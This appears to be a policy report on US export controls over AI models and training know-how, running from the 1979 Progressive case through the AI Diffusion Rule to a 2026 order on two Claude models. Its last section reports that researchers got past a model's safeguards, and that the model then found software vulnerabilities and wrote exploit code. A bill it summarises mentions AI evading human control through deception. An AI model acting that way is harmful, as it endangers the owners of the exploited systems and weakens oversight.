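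Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted the injunction. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, and considered it vital that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing this kind of information. He also weighed the damage to press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the possibility of helping to cause a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed it.

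His reasoning on know-how applies quite closely to AI. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, because it takes a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought the article might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He cited French physicists in the 1930s who left an elementary step out of their equations for a nuclear chain reaction, which nobody noticed for about a year.

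The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator pointing out that the information was already in published sources. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers then printed it. After another newspaper published a letter by Charles Hansen that also disclosed the secret, the government dropped its case. The appeals court vacated the injunction without deciding whether it had been constitutional, and *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979.

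### How well the comparison fits AI

People have drawn opposite lessons from this history. EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that export controls on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old controls on encryption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the encryption controls, the deemed-export rule and the born-secret doctrine as precedents for restricting AI research. These precedents show that the US government has been willing to control ideas, but they are weaker evidence that courts would allow it, since the government relaxed the encryption rules before any final ruling and dropped the *Progressive* case.

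The legal comparison works better for training methods than for finished models. A training recipe looks much like Snuffle because it is short, engineers can read it, and a researcher might reasonably want to publish it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are instructions to a machine which even experts cannot read, whereas people use source code and research papers to explain ideas to one another. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Another essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models themselves have a clear claim to be pure speech.

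If the government tried to stop such a researcher, it would probably have to meet the national security standard. Mark and Scher think that classifying AI research would lead to classic prior restraints, and that the government would need hard evidence of the danger. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. The harm from publishing a particular training method would be harder to prove, because it would depend on who used the method, what they built and how much sooner they built it. Congress could help the government's case by passing a specific law, as it had for nuclear weapons, but the government would still need evidence of the harm.

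Several practical differences make AI recipes easier to control than 1990s encryption. Encryption methods were in textbooks and on foreign websites, and anyone with a home computer could run them. The best training recipes are held by a handful of companies, and only an organisation with a lot of computing power can make full use of them. In this respect they resemble Morland's article more than PGP. Software companies opposed the encryption controls because they wanted to sell encryption worldwide, whereas AI companies mostly sell access to their models and already keep their recipes secret. AI companies would therefore have little reason to fight a ban on publishing those recipes, although they might well fight a rule that made it harder to employ foreign researchers.

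Despite these differences, a training method is still hard to contain. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a blog post by a software-security company, points out that a restriction on an AI model is more enforceable than one on encryption was, because customers reach the model through a service that its developer controls. That is true of closed-weight models, but an engineer can carry a training method away in their head. Leaks are less likely when a method has few holders, but once it is public, the government faces the same problem it did with PGP and the hydrogen bomb article.

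While they lasted, the encryption controls led many American companies to sell weakened versions of their software abroad, so foreign customers often got poorer encryption even though the stronger methods were public. Controls on AI know-how might also delay its spread without keeping it secret permanently. Whether the delay justifies the controls depends on how long it lasts and what the government does with the time.

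### Sharing know-how inside a company

Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their work, whereas an AI lab usually shares a training recipe only with its own staff and forbids them to pass it on. If BIS required a licence before the lab could show that recipe to a Chinese employee, it would be restricting a private conversation about a trade secret. None of the encryption cases decided whether the First Amendment allows such a restriction.

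Some of the government's older legal advice suggests that it might. Another Justice Department opinion from 1981, summarised in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, concluded that the government could require licences for arrangements to help foreign enterprises acquire or use technology. The department doubted that it could apply the same rules to a university lecturer, or to an American engineer who discusses theory with foreign friends at home. The lab's employee falls between these examples, because the conversation is commercial and may involve detailed instructions, but the enterprise that benefits is American.

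Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a company's proprietary algorithms differently from an academic's work, and they note that courts have often upheld restrictions on what software does. In 2008, for instance, a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, rejecting his argument that code is speech. A lab could reply that a training recipe is mostly an explanation for other engineers, and that the company's wish to keep it secret does not entitle the government to choose who hears it. Fletcher gave that argument some support in a footnote, observing that the encryption rules also restricted communication with foreign nationals inside the United States and so could limit free speech at home. But she was writing about a scientist who wanted to publish, and the court later withdrew the opinion.

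## American attempts to list AI techniques, 2018 to 2025

The encryption cases involved technology the government had already listed for control, but the United States has struggled to decide which AI technology to list. In 2018 Congress told the President to look for new technologies to control, and BIS soon asked the public about nearly every branch of AI. That effort led to one narrow control, on software for training image-recognition systems, and the control appears to have lapsed in 2023. Two later bills would have gone much further, but neither has become law.

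### What section 1758 requires

Section 1758 of ECRA requires the President to lead a continuing search for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that the main existing controls miss. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments take part. Congress did not define "emerging" or "foundational" any further. Under the U.S. Code, the agencies have to take three things into account:

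- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- how controls might affect its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

The agencies have to weigh these points, but a technology does not have to pass all three. They must also invite public comment.

Once the agencies identify a technology, the Commerce Department must control it, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. The department can write a general rule or tell a single company that it needs a licence, as BIS did in its June 2026 order on two Claude models. It cannot use section 1758 to control "informational materials" such as books and films, which an older law on emergency economic powers protects. The State Department must propose each control to the international groups that agree on shared control lists.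 If a group has not adopted the control after three years, the responsible agency can decide whether the United States should keep the control on its own.

Listing an AI technique would affect investment as well as exports. Any technology that BIS identifies as emerging also becomes a "critical technology" for the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies (Debevoise, *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on "Emerging Technologies"?*, 2019). An AI start-up with a listed training method might therefore need government approval to accept a foreign investor as well as to share the method with a foreign engineer.

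The three considerations are easier to apply to products than to secrets. Officials can buy a foreign chip and test it, but they cannot easily learn whether a Chinese lab already uses an unpublished American training method. If it does, a licence requirement burdens the American lab and achieves nothing. Cremean argues that agencies have imposed so few controls on AI software because many would be ineffective. She still thinks regulators should keep reviewing the question, because AI is changing quickly.

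### The 2018 notice

In *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (November 2018), BIS asked the public how to identify emerging technologies. It listed 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Under AI it gave 11 examples that together covered most of the field, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation and AI chips.

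BIS asked what criteria to use, how advanced each technology was in other countries, and how controls would affect American leadership, but it did not propose any controls at this stage. It also said it did not want to extend its authority to fundamental research. Debevoise counted nearly 250 responses from companies, universities and other groups.

Many commenters objected that AI was not "emerging". CDT (2019), a digital-rights group, noted that people had used expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, for almost 40 years, and that work on processing human language went back to the 1950s. The Center for Data Innovation (2018) wanted BIS to leave AI out of export controls, arguing that most of its uses were civilian and that foreign companies would take the sales American companies lost.

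Technology companies also worried about how controls would affect their staff. The Internet Association's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019), a comment on behalf of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and others, asked BIS to exempt deemed exports and intra-company transfers from any new control. It argued that a licence requirement often works as a ban, because hiring and research decisions move faster than licensing. *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging Technologies'* (Schwarber, 2019) reports that venture capitalists said deemed-export licences would be a heavy burden for start-ups that recruit abroad. IBM was more open to controls and supported a "narrow list" of emerging technologies, but thought many of BIS's categories were too old and too widely available to belong on it.

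Universities welcomed the promise on fundamental research and asked for precise rules. In the Council on Governmental Relations' *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2019), five university and medical-school associations urged BIS to keep its existing "required" test and not to control technology merely because it was "capable for use with" something sensitive.

Most of these commenters stood to lose sales, staff or research partners, but their point about availability was sound. In 2018 leading AI labs still published many of their best methods, which put those methods outside the EAR. Their argument is weaker for the training methods that labs now keep secret.

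### A control on software for analysing satellite images

BIS's first control on AI software after the notice was much narrower than the categories it had asked about. In January 2020, BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created an entry, 0D521, for certain programs that train a neural network to find objects in images of the Earth's surface. An intelligence agency might use such a program to search satellite photographs for missile launchers. The entry covered only software specially designed for this purpose that did all of the following:

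1. It gave the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what the network should and should not look for.
2. It made the positive examples more uniform by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition system, to detect the object from those examples.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

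Exporters needed a licence to send the software anywhere except Canada, and the only standing exception was for the US government. BIS used a procedure from 2012 that let it impose the control immediately and take comments afterwards.

A developer could avoid the entry by leaving out any one of the four features. A program operated by typed commands would have fallen outside the entry because it had no graphical interface. So would one that used a non-convolutional network, such as the vision transformer, an image-recognition model that Google researchers published in October 2020.

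The entry covered software but not the know-how behind it. BIS left the corresponding technology entry, 0E521, empty. An American engineer therefore needed no licence under this rule to explain to a foreign colleague how to build such a program.

The temporary control initially lasted a year, and BIS could extend it for two more if the United States asked an international group to adopt it. The government proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that agrees on a shared list of dual-use items. According to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS extended the control to 6 January 2023. Any further extension would have needed a national security or foreign policy finding from the head of BIS and a published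 notice.

In June 2026, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still gave 6 January 2023 as the expiry date and listed no later amendment. Unless BIS moved the software to another entry, it has been EAR99 since that expiry date.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission criticised the Commerce Department for asking the public about emerging and foundational technologies without then producing the lists that the commission believed ECRA required.

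### The ENFORCE Act

In May 2024 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, with another Republican and two Democrats. The committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that BIS had no clear authority over AI systems themselves, so an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a licence.

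Under Section 2 of the bill, an AI system would be "covered" if it performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to national security, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so. The examples were helping people to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards against misuse would not exempt a system. The definition also included any system that resembled models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly, even without test results for that system. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a permanent definition.

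Sections 3 and 4 would have applied to know-how by allowing the government to require a licence for any activity by an American, anywhere in the world, that might support the design, development or use of a covered system. If an American engineer in Singapore advised a Chinese lab on how to train such a system, the government could have required a licence for the advice even if it contained no listed technology. The committee gave the example of requiring American labs to carry out security checks before working with labs linked to the Chinese military.

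Section 5 would have updated an exception in the emergency-powers law that protects informational materials. The exception removes that protection from materials under export control, but it refers to a 1979 act that ECRA has largely replaced. The bill would have made it refer to ECRA instead, which would probably have made it harder for a company to argue that its model weights or training manuals were protected. The bill contained no new penalties because ECRA's existing ones would have applied.

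In remarks published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McCaul compared AI's potential to the Manhattan Project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* defended the bill as a clarification that imposed no new restrictions by itself. That was true, but it understated the controls the government could later have imposed under the bill, especially on Americans' advice and services. The American Action Forum (2024), a free-market research group, thought the bill would probably reduce adversaries' access to American AI but warned against overly broad controls.

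The committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 3 on 22 May 2024, according to LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024). The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025. BIS listed certain model weights under its existing powers that same month, so it evidently did not share the committee's doubts that it had the authority to do so.

### The Hawley bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, took a much broader approach in the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. He introduced it on 29 January 2025, shortly after a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made American technology shares fall sharply. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, his office described the aim as "cutting China off from American ingenuity".

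The definitions in section 2 of the bill cover any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. Technology includes chips, hard drives and cloud services made to run AI. Intellectual property includes patents, trade secrets and anything under copyright. The definition of AI is just as broad and would cover even a payroll spreadsheet, because it includes any system that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes".

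Section 3 would ban Americans from exporting such technology to China or importing it from there, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Unlike ECRA, the section has no licensing system. It also has no exception for published work, so an American who downloaded DeepSeek's freely available weights could be breaking the import ban. Wilful violators would face ECRA's criminal penalties, and others would face its civil fines.

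The bill also uses ECRA's definition of "export", which includes deemed exports. It does not specify whether showing a training recipe to a Chinese employee in California would count as an export "to" China.

Section 4 of Hawley's bill would add a chapter on AI research to the federal criminal code. According to his office, American companies could no longer do AI research in China or with Chinese companies, and other provisions would bar them from investing in Chinese AI. The chapter defines "entities of concern" as Chinese universities, laboratories, companies and government bodies, including those in Hong Kong and Macau. The definition covers institutions, so Chinese citizenship alone would not make someone an entity of concern.

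*The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) argues that the bill could hurt American technical leadership instead of protecting it. The bill has no co-sponsors, and in July 2026 LegiScan still listed it as awaiting action in the Judiciary Committee.

Later proposals have focused on chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act, introduced in the House in December 2025, would amend ECRA to require individual licences for exports of advanced chips. Senators introduced a bill with the same title (2026) in April 2026. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June 2026 defines the chips it covers partly by how many gigabytes of data they can move per second.

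### Why training methods are hard to define

A training method has no metric equivalent to a chip's bandwidth in gigabytes per second. If BIS listed reinforcement learning as a whole, the control would cover software that learns to play video games or run a building's heating, as well as the training of a frontier model.

BIS could instead list one particular method, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. But a developer can get a similar result without that method's reward model. When the main model has struck the best balance between earning reward and staying close to its starting point, the reward r for an answer equals β log(p/p₀) plus a constant, which is the same for every answer to a given question. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, putting this into the reward model's formula, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), cancels the constant and gives

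−log σ(β log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − β log(p(B)/p₀(B)))

The developer can train the main model to minimise this quantity directly. Stanford researchers published this shortcut, called direct preference optimisation, in 2023. BIS could not control either method because both are public, but a company might rework a secret method in the same way to escape a narrow listing.

The universities proposed listing only technology "required" to develop specific weapons or intelligence tools, and only if no other country had it or was developing it. This would protect ordinary research. It would also leave almost every general training method off the list, because the same method can produce a chatbot or a military planning tool.

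Microsoft (2020), in a joint proposal with OpenAI, recommended controlling harmful users and uses instead of setting limits based on technical performance. The two companies argued that such limits would soon become outdated and would block beneficial uses along with dangerous ones. They proposed building controls into the technology, such as identity checks and hardware that blocks unauthorised code. These controls could work for a model that customers reach through its developer's servers, but they would do little for a training recipe, which people can read without passing an identity check.

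The Internet Association suggested that BIS could sometimes let companies export without a licence if they reported what they sent. BIS could use the reports to learn which techniques mattered before deciding what to restrict. This would be cheaper for companies than licensing, but they would have to describe their most valuable secrets to the government, and BIS would still have to define what they must report.

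The ENFORCE Act was written to control Americans' help with dangerous AI systems, and it defined those systems instead of the methods used to build them. This makes the rule harder to escape by changing methods. However, an engineer who gives advice early in a project may not know what the finished model will be able to do, and much of that advice would also improve a harmless model. A licensing officer would have to predict what a training run would produce.

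## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and its rescission

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that model weights had never faced export restrictions before. The rule did not control the know-how used to produce the weights, so BIS avoided having to define a training method. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed most of it in November 2026.

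Most of the rule concerned chips. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories could buy advanced chips for use there with little paperwork. The rule kept the existing strict limits on sales to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Sales to all other countries were capped, with a default allowance per country equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through the end of 2027.

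### The entry for model weights

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a threshold that also appears in China's draft controls of October 2026. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and cleaning data did not. BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for a model's capability and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It did not set the threshold lower because developers already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide, and foreign companies had similar models.

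BIS also tried to stop developers from getting around the threshold through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a lab trained a large closed-weight model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, then used its unpublished outputs to train a small one with 10²⁵. The small model alone would be far below the threshold, but if more than a tenth of its training used those outputs, the lab would have to add the operations used to train the large model and generate the data. The total would be at least 1.3 × 10²⁶, so the entry would cover the small model too.

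Open-weight models were exempt, as published information usually is under the EAR. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that for the time being the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. A developer could also train an open model a moderate amount further, normally up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and keep the result secret without bringing it under the entry.

The threshold could rise but not fall. BIS exempted any closed-weight model trained with fewer operations than a developer using the best published methods would need to match the most capable open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Epoch AI estimates that open models in 2026 are about four months behind the leading models. If that gap persists, the control on any particular model might have lapsed within months of its release.

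Under this exemption, the better a lab's unpublished methods were, the more capable a model it could export without a licence. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with published methods, a lab with secret methods three times as efficient could use 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model much better than any open one, and the entry would not cover it.

### Allied countries and foreign models

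The entry required a licence for every destination in the world. For companies headquartered outside the United States and the 18 listed allies, BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless given a strong reason not to. BIS reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights through a single leak might have the model's full capabilities permanently, and could copy the weights to anyone.

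Companies headquartered in the allied countries, which included Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. A company's headquarters mattered more than where it received or stored the weights. A British company could keep them in a secure data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company needed a licence to receive them even at an office in London. Neither company needed a licence to use the model through an app or online service, because BIS put no new limits on such access.

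The rule also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad. If a French lab used chips subject to American export controls to train a closed-weight model above the threshold, the weights became subject to the EAR, and the lab needed an American licence to send them to a Brazilian customer. The weights remained subject to the EAR even if the lab later fine-tuned the model on other chips. BIS expected this to cover practically every foreign model above the threshold, because it believed nobody could do that much training without advanced chips.

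### Why BIS chose weights

In the rule's preamble, BIS argued that a model's architecture (the design of the network) and code produce only meaningless output without its weights. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and a rival can reverse-engineer them more easily than it can train new weights. A rival that had everything except the weights would still need thousands of advanced chips to train its own, and the rest of the rule was meant to deny those chips to countries of concern.

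The argument is convincing about the use of an existing model but less so about a rival's ability to build the next one. In the same preamble, BIS credits "proprietary algorithmic advances" with helping closed-weight developers get more capability out of the same computing power, so it knew that secret methods mattered. It was relying on the chip controls to contain anyone who obtained those methods, but the controls are less effective when a better method reduces the number of chips a developer needs.

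Weights are also easier to guard than training recipes, although BIS did not give this as a reason. The rule's security standards required any connection fast enough to extract a model's weights within six months to go through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, so a thief would need about 127 kilobytes per second to send it in six months. At that speed, a ten-page training recipe of 30 kilobytes would take a quarter of a second, and two megabytes of training code about 16 seconds. A speed limit that protects the weights would therefore not prevent theft of the recipe.

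### What the rule left free

The rule put no licence requirement on model architectures, training methods, training source code or the expertise of a lab's staff. A neighbouring entry, 4E001, did not cover training methods either, because it applies to technology for developing and producing listed computers and software, not other technology, and BIS had classified model weights as technology. BIS also did not list training software. An unpublished method for training a controlled model therefore remained EAR99.

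The rule mentions training know-how once, in its security standards for data centres abroad. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text, operators had to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" at the same high level as advanced weights. They also had to vet staff with unescorted access, excluding people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services and running additional checks on people who had worked for Chinese companies. These were conditions for receiving chips or weights on easier terms. They did not restrict what a lab in California could tell a visitor, and BIS specified that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code.

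The licence requirement for weights also applied to deemed exports, but an exemption covered most of the people likely to need access. The preamble describes it as covering anyone employed by a company based in the United States or a listed ally, but section 742.6(a)(13) of the regulation exempts only "permanent regular employees". An American lab could therefore give a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff access to the weights without a licence, but would have needed one for a Chinese visitor or short-term contractor. The Californian subsidiary of a Chinese company would also have needed a licence for its own Chinese staff.

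### A controlled model with an uncontrolled recipe

Suppose a Californian lab had trained the hypothetical model from earlier, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and had kept its weights secret. Suppose also that the lab wanted to do business with a company in Beijing after the rule's compliance date of 15 May 2025, that no open model came close to the lab's model, and that BIS had enforced the rule.

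The lab would have needed a licence to send the weights to Beijing, and BIS would almost certainly have refused it. But the lab could have emailed the Beijing company its data mixture, learning rates, reinforcement-learning methods and training code, and sent an engineer to explain them, without a licence, provided the company was not on a restricted list and the lab did not know of a prohibited use.

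The Beijing company would still have had to train the model. A leading chip of 2023 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. With 10,000 such chips, the training run would take

(1.2 × 10²⁶) / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10⁷ seconds

or a little under a year. If the company's own methods would have needed twice as much compute for the same result, the recipe would have saved it almost another year. The chip controls could have made the 10,000 chips harder to get, but no part of the rule would have prevented the saving.

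BIS controlled model weights even though American labs were as unlikely to give those away as they were to sell their best recipes to a Chinese competitor. The labs' reluctance to sell recipes is one reason a gap like this can seem harmless.

### The May 2025 announcement

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts that the Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation, and promised a much simpler replacement. According to Kharon, a risk-intelligence company, the department also objected on diplomatic grounds that the rule had downgraded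 dozens of countries to second-tier status.

All these objections apply more to the chip caps than to the entry for model weights, which affected only a handful of developers. BIS still dropped both together.

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips concerned, welcomed the rescission. It had opposed the rule from the start, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes. Several governments had also protested, and the European Commission had complained that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. Anthropic, which develops Claude, had publicly supported the rule two weeks before the rescission. It had asked BIS to lower the limit on chip sales without a licence and to spend more on enforcement. That debate was also mostly about chips, and the loss of the control on weights attracted much less attention.

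### Eighteen months of uncertainty

The rule remained in the regulations because an agency cannot repeal a regulation with a press release. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a regulatory blog post, reports that BIS sent a draft final rule to a White House office for review on 26 February 2026. BIS had earlier described the project as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule and creating a "more streamlined framework" for AI exports. The office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn the draft.

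In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the rule's status in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule. GAO concluded that the rule remained legally in effect, and that the blanket decision not to enforce it was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury, which traces GAO's decision to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, warned companies that they might still face some legal risk. The government has five years to bring a case under ECRA, so a later administration could in theory have pursued exports made while BIS was not enforcing the rule. A company would have had a good defence, since BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule.

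According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to formally rescind the Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026. The rescission came in the rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the remote-access rule removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule, but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of American controls over foreign-made advanced chips. BIS's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the Diffusion Rule.

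The November rule replaces parts of the old chip controls but adds no entry for model weights or training methods, and the general US control list currently covers neither. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

### The guidance on training AI models

BIS issued three guidance documents with the May 2025 announcement. In one, it said that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would break American export controls, and in another it advised companies on how to avoid selling to smugglers. The third, a policy statement on AI training, came closer to covering know-how than anything in the Diffusion Rule.

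The policy statement explained how BIS's existing "catch-all" controls, which depend on the purpose of a transaction and can apply to unlisted items, might affect AI training. BIS warned that companies might need a licence if they knew that a model was being trained for a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo and would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning applied to companies that sold chips to a cloud provider for such training, cloud providers that switched chips they already had to that purpose, and Americans who helped with the training.

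The warning about Americans rests on section 744.6 of the EAR, often called the "US persons" rule. It requires a US person to have a licence to "support" certain activities abroad, mainly work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, or for the military-intelligence services of China, Russia and some other countries. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such work. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, so an engineer cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions.

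Unlike the deemed-export rule, this rule controls what a person does, whatever information they use. An American who taught a Chinese military-intelligence unit to train language models would need a licence even if every method came from published papers. The two rules also classify people differently. Under this rule, a US person is any American citizen or permanent resident, anywhere in the world, and anyone else who is physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a foreign person under the deemed-export rule when a colleague shows them a listed design, but a US person under this rule when they advise someone in Beijing.

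### How close this comes to a control on training help

Section 744.6 already imposes a broad control on helping a narrow set of customers train AI models. It covers tacit skill, which no entry on the Commerce Control List can describe, and it does not require BIS to decide which methods are dangerous.

Its weakness is that it depends on what the helper knows about the customer's plans. If an American consultant shows a Chinese company how to make reinforcement learning more stable, and the company says it is building a shopping assistant, the consultant needs no licence. If the company later adapts the model for an intelligence agency, the consultant has broken no rule, unless there were signs of this at the time. The customer's purpose is often fairly clear from a missile part, but not from general training advice. The rule's focus on military intelligence also leaves out much of what worries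 supporters of wider controls, including Chinese companies that simply want to catch up with American ones.

BIS has used section 744.6 more aggressively for chips. In October 2022 it notified Americans that they needed a licence to support chip development or production at Chinese factories that made advanced chips, even if they knew of no military customer. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in weapons or military-intelligence work. Within days, American engineers and equipment suppliers stopped work at several Chinese factories. A similar notice covering Chinese labs that train models above a certain size would effectively control training help. The May 2025 guidance instead left Americans free to help a Chinese lab train a frontier model as long as they did not know of a prohibited use.

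## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest Claude models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. The order restricted the use of finished models, not the know-how for training them. But the department could apply the same powers to that know-how, in some respects more easily.

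### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly.

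A week before the launch, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the executive order expressly created no licensing requirement. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

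At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the letter required a licence for any export of either model, including deemed exports, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers within hours, but its older models stayed available.

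Daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence, as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts the number of partners at around 100. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day.

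### The dispute over the risk

In his first letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's version of events, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort after the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

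Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to do one thing it should refuse, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. The company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them.

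Lutnick gave no technical evidence in his letter, so most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down. However, more than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, supported Anthropic's position and asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions.

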